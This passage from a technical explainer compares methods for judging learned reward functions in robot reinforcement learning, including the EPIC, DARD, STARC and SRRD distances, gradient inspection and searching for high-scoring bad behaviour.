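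In the maze experiment, the reward learned from comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward, while the two learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78. EPIC thus required no policy training to identify the rewards that would fail. In a simpler task, a rough estimate of the distance took 17 seconds to compute.

### Why the answer depends on the chosen moves

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to make such measurements fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. With moves from a random policy, which rarely gets that far, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017. With moves from an expert, it was 0.00005. Only a mixture of the two visited the false goal often enough to reveal the difference, giving a distance of 0.397. Policies trained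 on Mirage had an average return of −30.4.

The chosen moves are the coverage distribution, and the theory depends on them too. EPIC guarantees that the loss from using the wrong reward is at most

16 × K × (typical size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ).

K is the largest ratio of how often the best policy for either reward makes a move to how often that move occurs in the coverage distribution. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 160 times the typical reward. Earning the typical reward at every step forever would yield only 100 times the typical reward after discounting, so the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

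A small distance on the labelled clips is poor evidence that a learned reward can be trusted, as it was for the feeding reward learned from noisy labels. The behaviour used to measure the distance should include random behaviour, skilled behaviour and whatever the optimiser produces.

### What DARD and STARC change

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates the reward on impossible moves, such as an arm jumping from one side of the table to the other. A learned reward has never seen such moves and may give them arbitrary values. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, which uses a model of the robot's movements to draw next states that are possible or nearly so:

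C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state the robot could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′.

DARD corrected a wrong ranking by EPIC on Reacher. The researchers learned one reward from synthetic comparisons and another directly from numerical rewards. Policies trained on the comparison-based reward had a return of 32.8, against 82.3 for the other. Using moves from a random policy, EPIC put the comparison-based reward closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD put it farther away (0.064 against 0.050). Both DARD distances are small, although the comparison-based reward trained far worse policies, so a low distance doesn't show that a reward will train a good policy.

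DARD is unreliable when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, because errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues warn that this happens in robot tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards, such as distance to a goal. DARD also assumes that the robot's movements won't change much after the test.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes one more harmless difference. Suppose a push sends a block left or right with equal probability. Paying 1 for either result has the same average as paying 2 for left and 0 for right, so no policy's expected return changes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that EPIC and DARD treat these rewards as different. One STARC method converts R to

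C(s, a) = average over possible next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)],

where V is the return that a fixed policy, such as a random one, would collect from each state. It then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For finite sets of states and actions, the distance also gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. In small random worlds, the correlation with actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for this STARC distance.

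Estimated distances between rewards can differ substantially from their theoretical values. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward, which should be 2 away. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to sampling noise. The estimates still ranked the three rewards correctly, so a laboratory could use random and negated rewards as reference points, but it shouldn't read much into the absolute number.

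In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that estimating V can be nearly as demanding as training a policy. They also show that EPIC and DARD become distorted when the data contain few of the possible moves. Their alternative, SRRD, adds more averages to the standard form to reduce this distortion.

These distances all require a second reward for comparison. For physical tasks, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a substitute for the true reward from a much larger set of human labels. The learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward, but that last distance is unknown on a real task.

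### Inspecting the reward's gradients

The gradient of the predicted reward shows how the reward responds to a small change in each input. An engineer can calculate gradients in minutes, without new labels, and look for inputs that affect the reward but shouldn't, and for inputs whose gradient has the wrong sign.

Tien and colleagues found that the reward learned for the Reacher task gave a small bonus for joint speed and rose as the arm moved away from the target along one axis. It also rewarded torque at one of the two joints, although the true reward penalises torque at both.

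A small gradient can matter more than a large one if its input varies more, as with the bonus for joint speed. The engineer should therefore multiply each gradient by how much its input varies as the policy runs. Tien and colleagues plotted gradients and input ranges side by side, which showed why the arm spun.

Checking the reward's gradient works best when the reward has a short list of inputs with physical meanings. A gradient for one pixel of a camera image is much harder to interpret. The gradient can also look correct on the labelled clips even if the reward is wrong elsewhere. For example, r(x) = x has exactly the right gradient on the robot's side of the mouth, but it keeps increasing past the mouth.

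### Searching for high-scoring bad behaviour

A laboratory can search for errors in a learned reward rather than wait for them to appear during policy training. It freezes the reward model, uses its strongest optimiser to maximise the model's reward in simulation, and shows a person the highest-scoring episodes. If the person rejects even one episode that scores above good behaviour, this proves that the reward is wrong for some behaviour the optimiser can reach.

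Bakshi and Bose effectively ran this check with a planner modelled on UBP2. The planner samples many plans, keeps the highest-scoring ones, samples new plans around those, and repeats. With the learned reward, its true return on the plate task was only 68. The same planner did very well with the true reward, so the low return is evidence against the reward model.

The search should begin from many different states and include unusual plans, since an optimiser that starts near competent behaviour may never move away from it. People can also rate hypothetical behaviour. McKinney and colleagues describe earlier work by Reddy and colleagues that used a learned model of the world to generate varied episodes for people to rate. The robot never has to carry out the dangerous episodes, but people may rate behaviour that the real robot couldn't produce.

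Failing to find a bad episode is weaker evidence than finding one. A laboratory can test its search by planting a false goal in a copy of the reward, as Gleave and colleagues did with Mirage, and checking whether the search finds it. Any bad episodes the search finds are useful as new comparisons. But once the reward model has trained on them, they no longer test it, so the search has to start again from different states.
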